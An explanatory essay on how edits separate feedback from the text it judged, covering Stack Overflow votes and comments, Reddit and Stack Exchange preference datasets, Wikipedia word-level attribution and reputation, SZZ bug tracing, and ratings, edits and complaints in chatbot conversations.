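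There seems to be no published figure for how many voters return after an edit. The nearest evidence concerns accepted answers. The person who asks a question can mark one answer as accepted and later move the mark to another. *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow* examined 52,177 answers with comments containing words such as "deprecated" or "outdated", and found none where the asker moved the mark afterwards. A count of exactly zero suggests that the records may not capture every switch. Even so, casual voters are probably not much more diligent than askers about updating their judgements.

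If Stack Exchange cleared a post's votes after every edit, the author of answer A could have erased 30 deserved downvotes by adding a full stop, and a vandal could erase a rival's upvotes the same way. Keeping the old votes is safer as long as software can't tell a correction from a trivial edit. But the score then reflects the answer's whole history, so it may mislead readers who want to know whether the current text is any good.

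### Comments that outlive the fault

Readers can also criticise an answer in a comment underneath it. *Reading Answers on Stack Overflow* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports that Stack Overflow describes comments as temporary "Post-It" notes. If a comment points out a fault and the author fixes it, the comment is no longer needed, but it stays on the page unless somebody deletes it. Later readers can't downvote it, because Stack Overflow allows only upvotes on comments.

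Zhang and colleagues describe a comment that pointed out a flaw in a Stack Overflow answer more than two years after the asker had accepted it. The comment reached a score of 1,135, three times the answer's 376. If the author fixed the flaw, the comment would keep its upvotes. It would probably also stay visible while newer comments stayed hidden, because Stack Overflow shows only the top five comments by default.

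Comments often lead to edits. *SOTorrent* examined 50 posts with a comment made within ten minutes before or after an edit, and the comment and the edit were clearly related in 34 of them. In a typical case, a user posted an answer, received three comments from the asker, replied once and edited the answer three times, all within 35 minutes. A reader today sees only the final version of the answer above those comments. *On Using Stack Overflow Comment-Edit Pairs to Recommend Code Maintenance Changes* (2021), It Will Never Work in Theory's summary of research by Henry Tang and Sarah Nadi, reports that the comments that prompt edits are most often about fixing an error. These comments are also the most likely to mislead readers once the error has been fixed.

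The best evidence that such comments survive comes from the study of obsolete answers. Of 669 answers that commenters had correctly called obsolete, users updated 20.5% (about 137) after the comment. In one case, a commenter objected within two minutes that the code relied on an obsolete function, and the author replaced the function. The comment is still in the data, so a later reader finds a warning about a function that the answer no longer uses.

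However, the researchers found these answers by searching for comments that still existed, so they would have missed any case where the commenter deleted the complaint after the answer was fixed. The study therefore shows that many comments remain after the fault they criticise has been fixed, but does not measure what share do.

In the other four-fifths of the 669 answers, the comment was right and nobody had updated the answer. *Analyzing Comment Induced Updates on Stack Overflow* (2019) also found many answers that had stayed the same despite comments that warranted a change. In a random sample of 3,000 comments on answers, Zhang and colleagues found that 17.3% pointed out a weakness. Yet of the 11.4 million answers with comments, 61.9% had never been edited, and only 14.1% had been edited after the comments. They call 14.1% an upper limit on how often answerers act on comments, because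 some of those edits will have been unrelated to the comments. But they seem to have compared the last edit with the latest comment. If so, an answer that was corrected and then received a "thank you" wouldn't count, and the true figure could be higher.

Jallow and Bugiel (2025), in *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, used software to identify security-related comments on 3.1 million posts. Only 98,139 of those posts, about 3%, had also received an edit whose description mentioned security. This figure understates how many authors responded, because about two-thirds of code edits had no description and the software may have mistaken other comments for security warnings. Even so, ignoring a critical comment because it is old will usually be a mistake. A reader has to check whether the words it criticised are still there, which is easier with a record of which edit introduced each word.

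### Research findings about a changing site

Researchers' judgements of Stack Overflow answers can also go stale. Stack Exchange publishes a copy of its content every quarter, and researchers often study a single copy. Jallow and Bugiel describe a piece of code, posted in January 2013, with three security weaknesses. A study using data from December 2018 correctly classified it as insecure and as never revised. By July 2020 somebody had fixed two of the weaknesses, so the study's classification no longer matched the current code. More than 350 of the study's results had changed in similar ways.

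To see how much this matters for research in general, Jallow and Bugiel reviewed 42 papers on the security or faults of code on Stack Overflow and repeated six of the studies with newer data. Two studies, both about the misuse of cryptographic functions in Java, gave stable results. The other four did not. One of these had reported that every JavaScript example in its sample of 336,643 broke at least one coding rule, and the repetition found nine that broke none, which hardly changes the picture. The other three changed more:

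| Subject | Original sample | Newer sample | Original result | Newer result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C and C++ code with security weaknesses: share improved after three or more revisions | 11,748 pieces of code | 30,254 pieces of code | 41.8% | 7.4% |
| A tool that detects insecure posts: share of its detections that were correct | 1,388 detections checked by hand | 1,788 detections checked by hand | 91% | 11% |
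| Python questions with at least one insecure answer | 10,861 questions | 12,095 questions | 18.1% | 4.9% |

Edits to old answers explain only part of these differences. The newer data also contain new posts, and the methods sometimes differed. For the C and C++ study, Jallow and Bugiel couldn't obtain the original program for recognising programming languages, so they skipped that step. They also used a newer version of the program that looks for weaknesses.

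The result for the detection tool is especially hard to interpret. The original paper reported 12,458 insecure posts, and Jallow and Bugiel found 30,359 in the newer data. But when they ran the published code on the data release used in the original paper, they found 26,550. Nearly four-fifths of the increase therefore appeared before they added any newer data. They attribute the tool's loss of accuracy to changes on Stack Overflow, but much of it may come from a difference between the published code and the code the original researchers ran.

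The Python study is the most convincing of the three, because Jallow and Bugiel reproduced its numbers exactly when they ran the original code on the original data. But the newer sample contained 72,202 answers, up from 44,966, so the fall from 18.1% to 4.9% doesn't mean that users repaired three-quarters of the insecure answers. To measure that, researchers would have to follow the same answers from one release to the next.

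Jallow and Bugiel recommend studying several releases and reporting trends, so that readers can tell a lasting problem from a temporary one. They don't conclude that the older papers were wrong. A finding about the site in 2018 remains true of 2018, but becomes stale when somebody cites it as a description of the site today. Readers can avoid this only if they know which release a study used, and nine of the 42 papers didn't specify one.

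### Votes as training data

Developers also use forum votes to train reward models, because paying people to compare answers is expensive and forums have already collected millions of votes. They usually take a question as the prompt, pick two answers with different scores, and label the higher-scoring one as preferred. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) did this with Stack Exchange answers. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) did it on a much larger scale, with about 15 million pairs.

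In the invented example, this method labels answer B (+10) as better than answer A (+2). If the developers use the current text of each answer, the reward model learns to score B above the corrected version of A, even though 42 of A's 72 votes were about the version with the error. That label does little harm, since A and B are about equally good. But an answer with 12 upvotes and 8 downvotes, a score of +4 and only 60% approval, would also be labelled better than A.

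A preference pair built from forum votes looks just like one that developers collect by showing a person two answers, but some of the voters may never have seen the stored text.

Descriptions of Stack Exchange preference data contain little about this problem. Wang and colleagues count the asker's acceptance as an extra upvote and leave out pairs with equal scores, but describe no filter for edits or for the age of answers. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) go further in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*. Their collection includes 137,994 ranked pairs of Stack Overflow answers, from which they drew a test of whether a model can predict votes. They correct for older answers tending to accumulate more votes, and for each kind of judgement they list what the judges could see. For Stack Overflow votes, the list includes the order of the answers and the accepted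 mark, but not whether voters saw the same text that the model is given.

The usual ways of processing scores do not solve the problem either. *Reinforcement learning for question answering in programming domain using public community scoring* (2024) converts votes to a logarithmic scale, adds a bonus for accepted answers and gives all negatively rated answers the same value. A logarithm shrinks large leads but keeps the answers in the same order, so B would still rank above A. Developers could require a minimum difference between scores, but A and B differ by eight points, so a minimum of five would not exclude the pair. Wang and colleagues trained models on pairs with differences of 1–2, 3–5, 6–10 and 11 or more points and got similar results, so there is little sign that large differences give better labels.

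Votes on Stack Exchange are evidently still useful for training. When Wang and colleagues trained the same model on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites, the Stack Exchange version scored 84.4 on RewardBench, a test of reward models, compared with 77.0 for Reddit and 69.0 for Quora. Most answers may also have few stale votes, since nearly four-fifths of edits on Stack Overflow happen on the day of posting, before many people have voted. Stale votes probably do most of their harm in answers that somebody rewrote after they had received many upvotes or downvotes. Developers could test this by training one reward model on all pairs and another without those answers, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

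*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* also describes data that avoids the problem. When a Wikipedia editor undoes somebody else's edit, the researchers pair the text from before and after that edit and label the restored version as better. The pair therefore contains the two versions that the editor judged.

### Exposure and edits on Reddit

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset contains 385,563 preference pairs from 18 Reddit communities on subjects such as cooking, physics and legal advice. Each pair is two comments replying to the same post. Earlier comments tend to have higher scores simply because more people see them, so the dataset includes a pair only if the comment with the higher score was posted later and had less time to collect votes.

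The dataset's documentation is inconsistent about this rule. The introduction gives it as above, and the field "seconds_difference", which records how long after the less preferred comment the preferred one appeared, is never negative. But in the list of selection criteria, the preferred comment was written "no later than" the other, which would defeat the rule's purpose. The list is probably a mistake, since the introduction and the field both match the reasoning behind the rule.

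The dataset's makers excluded edited posts, which ensures that voters and the reward model see the same question. Their criteria for comments cover scores and authors but not edits, even though the comments are the answers that people compare. A comment in the dataset may therefore differ from the version people voted on. The data give each comment's creation time but no edit time, so removing edited comments would require information from elsewhere.

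Edits also undermine the correction for exposure. Suppose one comment is posted at 9:00 with a serious mistake, and a second, mediocre comment is posted at 10:00. The first commenter corrects the mistake at noon, but the second comment already has a higher score and keeps its lead. The dataset's rule treats the second comment as having won despite being visible for an hour less, even though the corrected text of the first comment was visible for two hours less than the second comment. The rule compares the ages of the comments, but it should compare how long readers could see the wording that ends up in the dataset.

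The simplest remedy would be to exclude edited comments as well as edited posts. On Reddit this might remove little data, but on Stack Overflow it would remove a large part of it, including answers that their authors had improved. Many of the removals would be unnecessary. In June 2020 Stack Overflow adopted a new standard for formatting text, and a program edited 338,622 posts to make them comply. Developers would keep more data by excluding an answer only if it changed substantially after receiving a large share of its votes.

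## Tracing criticism to the edit that caused it

Most edits to Stack Overflow posts come from the people who wrote them, so a complaint about an edited answer usually has one likely target. A Wikipedia article can have thousands of revisions by hundreds of people, so anyone acting on a complaint has to work out whose contribution it concerns. The page history makes it easy to find the latest editor and the original author, but the complaint may be about someone else's contribution.

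Suppose four people write instructions for cooking red kidney beans, which can cause food poisoning if people undercook them:

| Revision | Editor | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dana | Soak the beans overnight. Boil them for ten minuts. |
| 2 | Eli | Soak the beans overnight. Boil them for two minuts. |
| 3 | Fay | Soak the beans overnight. Boil them for two minuts. Drain them. |
| 4 | Gus | Soak the beans overnight. Boil them for two minutes. Drain them. |

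A reader of revision 4 complains that two minutes is dangerously short. Dana, the original author, had written "ten". Eli introduced the mistake by changing it to "two", and Gus, the latest editor, only corrected the spelling of "minutes".

Software that tracks text in large pieces would identify Gus. Git, a program that stores the history of source code, has a "blame" command that shows who last changed each line. History Flow, an early tool for visualising Wikipedia articles, tracked whole sentences. Flöck (2016) notes in *Making Social Dynamics and Content Evolution Transparent in Collaboratively Written Text* that it therefore credited the whole sentence to anyone who corrected a spelling mistake in it.

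### Finding the author of each word

Flöck and Acosta (2014), in *WikiWho*, presented a method for tracing each word of an article to the revision that introduced it. The program goes through the revisions from oldest to newest and does the following with each:

1. It splits the text into paragraphs, sentences and words. Punctuation marks and the symbols of Wikipedia's formatting code count as words too.
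2. It looks for each paragraph among all the paragraphs that have ever appeared in the article. If it finds an identical one, every word in it keeps its recorded origin.
3. It does the same for each sentence in the remaining paragraphs.
4. It compares the words that are left with the unmatched words of the previous revision. Words that match keep their origin, and the others get the number of the current revision.

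In the example, every word of revision 1 is new. The first sentence of revision 2 is identical to Dana's, so its words keep their origin. In the second sentence, the comparison in step 4 shows that only "two" is new. In revision 3 both sentences are unchanged and only "Drain them." is new. In revision 4 "minutes" replaces "minuts". The program therefore traces "Boil them for" to Dana, "two" to Eli and "minutes" to Gus, so a complaint about "two" leads to Eli's edit.

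Suppose a vandal empties the page and Fay restores it. A program that compared each revision only with the one before would credit Fay with the whole page. WikiWho finds the old paragraph in step 2, so it still credits Dana, Eli and Gus with the words they wrote.

The method is less reliable when somebody restores a single word. If an editor changes "two" back to "ten", the new sentence doesn't match Dana's, because Dana misspelled "minutes" and Gus corrected it. Step 4 checks only the previous revision, which doesn't contain "ten", so the program would count "ten" as the editor's own word. If Gus had left the spelling alone, the whole sentence would have matched and the program would have credited Dana.

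Flöck tested the method on 40 English Wikipedia articles, ten from each of four size groups, the smallest being 100 to 500 revisions. The test set was 240 words or symbols, six picked at random from each article. Three researchers independently searched the page histories by hand for the revision that introduced each one. Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk then checked 80 of the answers, ten workers to each, and 89% of their judgements agreed with the researchers. Ten workers also checked each of the 67 cases in which WikiWho or a rival program, A3, gave a different answer from the researchers. Flöck dropped four of these cases because the workers didn't support the researchers' answer, and left out three articles that A3 couldn't process.

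Of the remaining 218 words, WikiWho traced 95% to the right revision and A3 traced 77%. The gap was widest in heavily edited articles and smaller in those with 100 to 500 revisions, where WikiWho scored 95% and A3 scored 87%.

The test may slightly overstate both programs' accuracy. Besides the four dropped cases, Flöck replaced three words on which the researchers couldn't agree, and these are probably the hardest to trace. For some, the surrounding text had changed so gradually that nobody could say whether the word was still the same one. But heavily edited articles made up a much larger share of the sample than they do of Wikipedia. Flöck left out articles with fewer than 100 revisions because both programs got nearly everything in them right.

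A correct trace can still mislead. If the reader complains about "two minutes", WikiWho will list both Eli and Gus, since it treats a corrected spelling as a new word. A person looking at the history would see that Gus only corrected the spelling, but a program that handed out penalties automatically wouldn't. Flöck suggests that software could treat a replacement as a correction if the old and new words are spelled almost alike. This would clear Gus, but it would also clear an editor who changed "the brake is now safe" to "the brake is not safe".

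### Survival as praise, removal as blame

Software that can track words through a revision history can also record what later editors do to them. Adler and de Alfaro (2007) treat this as feedback in *A Content-Driven Reputation System for the Wikipedia*. Authors gain reputation when later editors keep their contributions and lose reputation when those contributions are soon undone, so nobody has to give a rating.

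One of their measures compares three versions of an article, namely the version before an edit, the version after it, and a later version by somebody else. Let d be the amount of editing, in words, that separates two versions, with a replaced word counting as half. Then

edit score = [d(before, later) − d(after, later)] / d(before, after)

The score is 1 if the later version keeps the whole edit and −1 if it undoes the whole edit. Suppose an author adds a paragraph of 100 words. If the next editor deletes it, the score is (0 − 100)/100 = −1. If the next editor rewrites all 100 words, the score is (100 − 50)/100 = 0.5. The author still gets some credit because the next editor thought the subject worth a paragraph.

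Suppose that 90 of the 100 words are good and the other ten are an insult. An editor who removes only the insult gives the author a score of (90 − 10)/100 = 0.8. An editor who reverts the edit, restoring the earlier version, gives the author −1, the same as for 100 words of abuse. The same paragraph may score 0.8 or −1 depending on whether the other editor had time to pick out the good sentences. The full system widens this gap by multiplying negative scores by about 19.

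Judging an edit by whether it survives can also give its author too much credit. Fay and Gus both left Eli's "two" in place, which the system counts as two votes of confidence in Eli. But they may not have thought about the cooking time, since an editor who comes to fix a spelling mistake may not have read the rest of the page. The votes carry more weight if Fay and Gus have good reputations.

Adler and de Alfaro did find that reputation helps to predict which edits will last. Leaving out anonymous authors, 5.7% of edits on the French Wikipedia were short-lived, meaning that later editors undid them almost completely within a few revisions. Among authors with low reputations the figure was 23.9%. But when seven volunteers rated 680 revisions from the Italian Wikipedia, they often disagreed with what the removals seemed to imply:

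| Author's reputation | Short-lived edits rated bad | Short-lived edits rated good |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 66% | 19% |
| Normal or high | 16% | 68% |

The volunteers thought most of the short-lived edits by established authors were good. Editors often remove good text, for example when they update articles on current events, take down cleanup notices after the work is done, or move passages to other articles, which the software counts as deletion. A removal is therefore much weaker evidence against an established author than against a newcomer. But a newcomer whose good edit gets reverted has no record to offset it. The system also gives all new authors the same low reputation as proven vandals, so that vandals can't recover their standing by opening new accounts.

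### Whom did the revert reverse?

Researchers who study reverts usually look for two identical versions of a page and assume that the second version reversed every edit in between. This is quick to compute, but it can count people who repaired an article among those who damaged it. In Flöck's example, one editor adds several errors, two others each correct some of them, and a fourth restores the version from before the errors. The usual method lists all three earlier editors as reverted, although the fourth editor, like the two who made corrections, wanted to remove the errors.

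Flöck's alternative looks at individual words and counts one edit as a full revert of another only if it undoes everything the other edit did. In two surveys, Wikipedia editors judged pairs of edits that only one of the methods had identified as a full revert. For pairs identified only by the word-level method, 77% of the answers in one survey and 79% in the other were "full revert". For pairs identified only by the usual method, about a quarter of the answers were "full revert" and half were "no revert". The surveys covered just 34 such pairs, but a much larger comparison supports their results. *TokTrack* (Flöck, Erdogan and Acosta, 2017) traced all 13.5 billion words ever added to the articles then on the English Wikipedia. Of the pairs that the usual method identified as reverts, 73% were full reverts by the word-level definition, 13% were partial, and about 14% weren't reverts at all.

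The usual method also misses criticism of part of an edit. Flöck and colleagues found that 15% of revisions fully undid another revision, while 51% undid part of one. But most of the partial changes were small, and many were probably routine improvements, so it would also be wrong to count every one as criticism of the earlier author.

Wikimedia, the organisation that runs Wikipedia, also collects explicit judgements of edits and ties each one to a revision number. Volunteers look at the text before and after an edit and record whether the edit was damaging and whether the editor seemed to be acting in good faith. The text stored under a revision number doesn't change, so each judgement still refers to the text the volunteers saw, even after later edits to the article.

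However, the label describes the change, not the resulting page. Volunteers would presumably mark Eli's revision as damaging but well meant, and Gus's as harmless. Taking Gus's label to mean that revision 4 is a safe recipe would be a serious mistake. Each label also covers the whole edit, so an edit with 90 good words and a ten-word insult would get a single label.

### Tracing software bugs

Programmers often have better evidence of what a critic objected to, because someone eventually fixes the fault and the fix shows which lines had to change. Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller (2005), in *When Do Changes Induce Fixes?*, used such fixes to trace bugs to their origins. Their method, which other researchers named SZZ after its inventors' initials, starts from a bug report, finds the change that fixed the bug, and looks up who last touched each line that the fix altered or removed.

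In the paper's illustration, a user reports a bug on 3 April 2003. The later fix alters two lines of a file and deletes a third. Before the fix, programmers had last changed these lines on 12 February, 23 May and 10 June. The May and June changes can't have caused a problem reported in April, so the method normally rules them out. That leaves the February change, which had introduced a division by zero.

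The same check would help with complaints about any edited text, since a critic can't have objected to words added later. But the critic may have been using an old copy, so the date of the report only sets an upper limit on the date of the version they saw. SZZ also makes exceptions, such as for a change made after the report that was itself an attempted fix.

The method first connects each bug report to its fix by searching developers' notes for bug numbers. One note on Eclipse, a program for writing software, mentioned bug 53784 when the developer evidently meant 53284. Another read "Updated copyrights to 2004", which a simple search would take as a reference to bug 2004. Śliwerski and colleagues therefore compared each note with the bug's description, status and assigned developer. They found links for 47% of the fixed bugs in Eclipse and 55% of those in Mozilla, a family of internet programs.

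### Moved brackets and missing lines

*Automatic Identification of Bug-Introducing Changes* (Kim, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2006) shows how a formatting change can lead SZZ to the wrong person. A programmer called kim writes a line that prints a report when the report is missing instead of when it exists. Another programmer, ejw, then renames the function and moves a bracket from the end of the faulty line to a line of its own. Later, kai fixes the condition. SZZ attributes the bug to ejw, who was the last to touch the line before the fix and is in much the same position as Gus. In the same change as the fix, kai also rewords a comment and deletes a blank line. SZZ would trace the origins of those lines too, though neither could have made the program fail.

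Kim and colleagues improved the method by following each line across revisions and ignoring changes to comments, blank lines and formatting. They also ignored fixes that touched unusually many files and had two people check that the remaining changes were real repairs. They tried it on 500 revisions of Columba, an email program, and 1,000 revisions of part of Eclipse.

They report that their method removes 38–51% of false positives and 14–15% of false negatives. Going by their formulas, this means that 38–51% of the changes SZZ identified as causes were not on the improved list, and that SZZ missed 14–15% of the changes that were on it. These differences are SZZ's errors only if the improved list is right. The two human judges confirmed that the repairs were in fact repairs, but they did not confirm that the improved method had found the true causes.

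In *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle*, Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues (2021) tested several versions of SZZ against hand-checked bug fixes in which the developers themselves had named the change that introduced the bug. This is a better standard of comparison because it doesn't depend on any tracing program. It may still leave out the most obscure bugs, whose causes the developers never discovered.

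Better handling of formatting doesn't help when a bug is caused by missing code. Suppose a program crashes when a user leaves a form empty, and the fix adds a line that checks for this. The fix removes nothing, so SZZ has no old line to trace. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (2023), a study of the Linux kernel, calls such cases "ghosts". It also describes the reverse problem, where a programmer causes a bug only by deleting lines. SZZ can't identify that change either, because it looks for the change that added a faulty line. According to the study, researchers have paid relatively little attention to the causes that SZZ misses.

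A full record of deletions can sometimes help trace criticism about missing words. If the bean recipe once said "Throw away the soaking water" and an editor cut the sentence, the data collected by Flöck and colleagues would show which revision removed it. If nobody ever wrote the sentence, there is no edit to find, since every contributor left it out, including those who only corrected the spelling.

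### What did the critic object to?

A complete edit history can usually show who introduced a word, but not which words a critic had in mind. (The history may be incomplete on a forum with a grace period, where early edits aren't recorded.) A reader who gives the bean recipe a thumbs-down may have noticed the two minutes, disliked the curt style or wanted advice on salt. Even if WikiWho traced every word on the page correctly, Eli still wouldn't know whether the thumbs-down was about the cooking time.

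A later repair is only indirect evidence of what the critic meant. The person who makes it may misunderstand the complaint, or may also tidy several other things, as kai did. The repair also can't show who else shared responsibility, such as a colleague who approved the faulty code in review.

Sometimes no single edit contains the fault. Suppose Eli had written "two minutes" on a page about tinned beans, which are already cooked, and Fay later changed the title to "Dried kidney beans" without changing the instructions. Eli's instruction was correct at the time, and Fay's title would be fine above a different recipe. If a reader highlighted "two minutes", a word-level search would lead to Eli, although Fay's edit made the page dangerous. To see this, somebody has to read the page before and after Fay's edit and work out when the complaint would first have been justified.

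## Ratings of chatbot answers that are regenerated, edited or continued

Chatbots often keep less of a record than wikis, whose histories preserve the text a critic read even if nobody can tell which words the critic disliked. When a user asks for another answer, the new one may replace the old one, and users who complain three messages later rarely say which answer they mean. Few users leave explicit ratings either. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites a figure of 1–3% for thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Developers therefore try to learn from what users do next, but they have to guess what the user thought and which text the user was reacting to.

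### Regenerated answers

Cloudscape Design System's *Response regeneration* (2025), Amazon Web Services' guidance for chatbot designers, says that a regenerate button should send the model the same input again, replace the old answer with the new one, and remove any messages that followed the old one. Typing "try again" instead adds a new message to the conversation and leaves the old answer in place.

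In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) assumed that people regenerate a reply because it was bad, though some do so for other reasons. Working at Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with fictional characters, they labelled every regenerated reply as unsatisfactory and every other reply as acceptable. They trained a reward model on these labels, had the chatbot write several replies to each message, and showed users the one with the highest score. With 12 million labels, this made conversations 20.59% longer. A reward model trained on whether users kept talking made them 50.87% longer, but the comparison favours this second model, because it was trained to predict nearly the same thing that the researchers then measured.

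The gain of 20.59% suggests that people often regenerate an answer because they dislike it, at least in that app. Elsewhere, people use the button to collect alternatives. In *Where are options for choosing better answers in ChatGPT?* on OpenAI's forum, ZhurinovBeket described generating several variants of an answer to pick the best, and complained that each new one now erased the last. ChamJohn5 wanted to be able to switch between versions again for creative writing, editing and coding. These users may click the button only to see what else there is.

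Typed requests are just as ambiguous. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes a user who asked for 20 summer-camp themes, then 20 more creative ones, then 20 more. It classes the last message as a repeated attempt without feedback. The user may have been disappointed, or may have been delighted and wanted a longer list.

A rating given after regeneration applies to only one answer. Suppose a user asks for a bakery name, gets "Flour Power", regenerates the answer, gets "The Daily Crumb" and clicks thumbs-up. If the company stores the rating only with the question, nobody can later tell which name the user liked. If the chatbot keeps both names, the user may return to "Flour Power" and ask for a matching slogan. The conversation then has two branches, and the company can't use a rating of the slogan to judge "The Daily Crumb".

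To know which answer a rating refers to, the company has to give every answer its own identifier, store it with the identifier of the message it replied to, and record with each rating the identifier of the answer on the screen. Under Cloudscape's guidance, users can also stop an answer halfway and regenerate it, so the record should show how much of the text had appeared. A click on the regenerate button is best stored as a click and not as a thumbs-down. A user who sees the second answer and goes back to the first has given much better evidence of a preference than the click provides.

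### Edited answers

An edit contains more information than a click because it shows what the user changed. Gao and colleagues studied edits as feedback in 2024, using language models to simulate users. Each simulated user had hidden style preferences and edited emails or summaries to match them, and the writing model had to infer the preferences from the edits.

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, point out that developers can read the same edit in three ways. Let x be the request, y the model's draft and y′ the user's edited text:

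1. As a target: y′ is a good answer to x, so the model should learn to write it.
2. As a preference pair: y′ is better than y, though it may still be poor.
3. As a cost: the number of words the user had to change measures how bad y was.

If a user changes "Hey Sam, the report is late" to "Dear Sam, the report is late", the second sentence becomes the training target and the preferred answer in the pair, and the edit distance is one word out of six.

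Misra and colleagues compared the first two readings, and a mixture of them, using 20,000 simulated edits of summaries and 10,000 of emails. Thorough users corrected everything they disliked, while partial users corrected only some of it. The researchers then tested the trained models on thorough users and measured how much those users still had to edit, as a proportion of the length of the draft:

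| Training | Summaries, thorough users | Summaries, partial users | Emails, thorough users | Emails, partial users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Edited text as target | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference pairs (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Training a model to copy the edited summaries helped a lot when users had corrected everything and hardly at all when they had corrected only part. Training it on preference pairs alone made its summaries worse than no training when users had corrected everything, so neither way of using the edits is safe in general. The users were simulated and edited only to satisfy fixed preferences, while real people edit for other reasons too.

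Hospitals, for example, now use language models to draft notes from recorded consultations or medical records, and a doctor corrects each draft before signing it. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) examined 30,000 consultations from a commercial product of this kind and estimated that over 45% of the edited notes contained at least one addition or change that the model's input didn't support. If a doctor adds a blood result that arrived after the model wrote the draft, the edit improves the note but isn't a criticism of the model.

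Jeong and colleagues then tested the effect of training models on such edits. Since real edits are confidential, they built artificial ones. Three small models drafted summaries of 5,821 hospital stays, and GPT-5.5 revised the drafts to match what doctors had actually written. Training on the revised texts made the models cover more of what doctors recorded, but it also taught them to make things up. One model, Qwen-2.5-7B, fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point accuracy scale.

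To fix this, the researchers undid the unsupported changes in each revised text and kept the rest, which preserved much of the improvement with little or no loss of accuracy. Nurse practitioners compared summaries of ten hospital stays written by an untrained model and a model trained on the edits. When the trained model had learned from raw edits, they found the untrained model's summaries better supported by the records in eight cases. When it had learned from the filtered edits, its summaries were at least as well supported as the untrained model's in nine. The sample was small. GPT-5.5 both made and sorted the edits, but sorting them with Claude Opus 4.8 gave largely the same findings.

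A rating given after an edit can be ambiguous. Suppose the doctor adds the blood result, removes a wrong dose and then gives the note five stars. The doctor may be rating the finished note, which is partly their own work, or the model's draft. Attaching the stars to the draft would give a high rating to text that contains the wrong dose. The company therefore needs to keep the draft, the edited text as it stood when the doctor rated it, and the information the model had when it wrote the draft. It should also ask the doctor which text the stars are for, because the saved records alone can't show that.

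### Complaints later in a conversation

Suppose a user asks for help converting an American cake recipe, and the chatbot converts 350°F to 200°C instead of 177°C. The user then asks for a shopping list and ideas for drinks, and gets good answers to both. When the user next writes, "The cake burnt," the complaint is about the temperature, even though the latest answer is the list of drinks.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled the user's messages in 109 conversations and found that in later turns more than half contained feedback, which was rarely positive. They attributed all of it to the most recent answer, so a complaint about an earlier answer would count against the latest one. They acknowledge that users sometimes mean an earlier answer. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) tested labels that counted a chatbot's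 message as good if the person replied to it. The paper calls such labels coarse, since even an angry reply would count in the message's favour.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the wording of the reply. They show the model the user's next message, o, and check how this changes the probability of each word it has already written. For the word y_i in a conversation x, the signal is

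A_i = log [ P(y_i given x, o and the words before y_i) / P(y_i given x and the words before y_i) ]

A negative value means that the model would have been less likely to write the word if the user's reply had been in its input. In one of their examples, a user asks for a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet, the model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects to the extra words. If adding the objection to the input makes an extra word a tenth as likely, the word's signal is −2.3, and training makes the model less likely to write it.

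Training used 14,000 real conversations, which gave about 50,000 sets of a context, an answer and the next message. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general answer quality, and from 83.9 to 85.0 on IFEval, a test of following instructions. These conversations came from a collection selected for feedback. With randomly selected conversations, the scores rose less, to 50.7 and 84.5, and the score on hard technical questions fell slightly.

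When the next message had nothing to do with the answer, the signal was close to zero. In the cake example, the list of drinks would therefore probably not be penalized. But the method compares each message only with the answer just before it, so it would also miss the wrong temperature. Developers could run the same comparison on every earlier answer to see which one the complaint changes most.

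Even when the target is clear, a complaint may add a new requirement. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe, gets one and then says it should be vegan. The recipe was a fair answer to the original request. The researchers had a model decide which complaints should affect the answer for everybody who asks the same question, and it accepted 47.9% of them. A person who checked 165 of these decisions agreed with 86.1%.

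*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) divides messages into parts and sorts each part by its relation to the original request. A part is a fix if every fully correct answer must satisfy it, and a refinement if only some correct answers would. Everything else, such as a change of subject, gives no usable direction. In 15,000 examples from real users, the model Qwen3-8B labelled 19.4% of the parts as fixes, 42.9% as refinements and 37.7% as neither. The two teams counted different things, but both found that less than half of the feedback was a reason to change the answer for everybody.

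Li and colleagues teach fixes to the main model and leave refinements to a second component, which decides when each refinement applies. When they taught the main model both, the average score on their main test fell from 53.2 to 51.1. Liu and colleagues may have met the same difficulty. They had a stronger model rewrite answers that users had complained about, with or without seeing the complaint, and trained smaller models on the rewrites. With conversations from WildChat, a public collection, showing the stronger model the complaint raised one smaller model's score from 5.77 to 6.32 on a test with short questions, but lowered the score from 51.66 to 31.80 on a test with longer and more precise requests. The researchers suggest that learning to guess unspoken wishes may make a model worse at following clear instructions.

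Don-Yehiya and colleagues nevertheless argue that complaints are more useful than such tests imply. In real conversations, a large model fixed the problem in 89% of cases when it was given the complaint and 70% when it wasn't. For a small model the figures were 53% and 26%. When only the answer written with the complaint had fixed the problem, they had another model judge which answer was better. It chose the fixed answer in just 34% of the large model's cases and 54% of the small one's. However, a model also decided whether each problem was fixed, and on real conversations its decisions agreed only weakly with a human check (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). On artificial errors agreement was much better, at 0.81, and the judge chose the large model's fixed answer 54.6% of the time.

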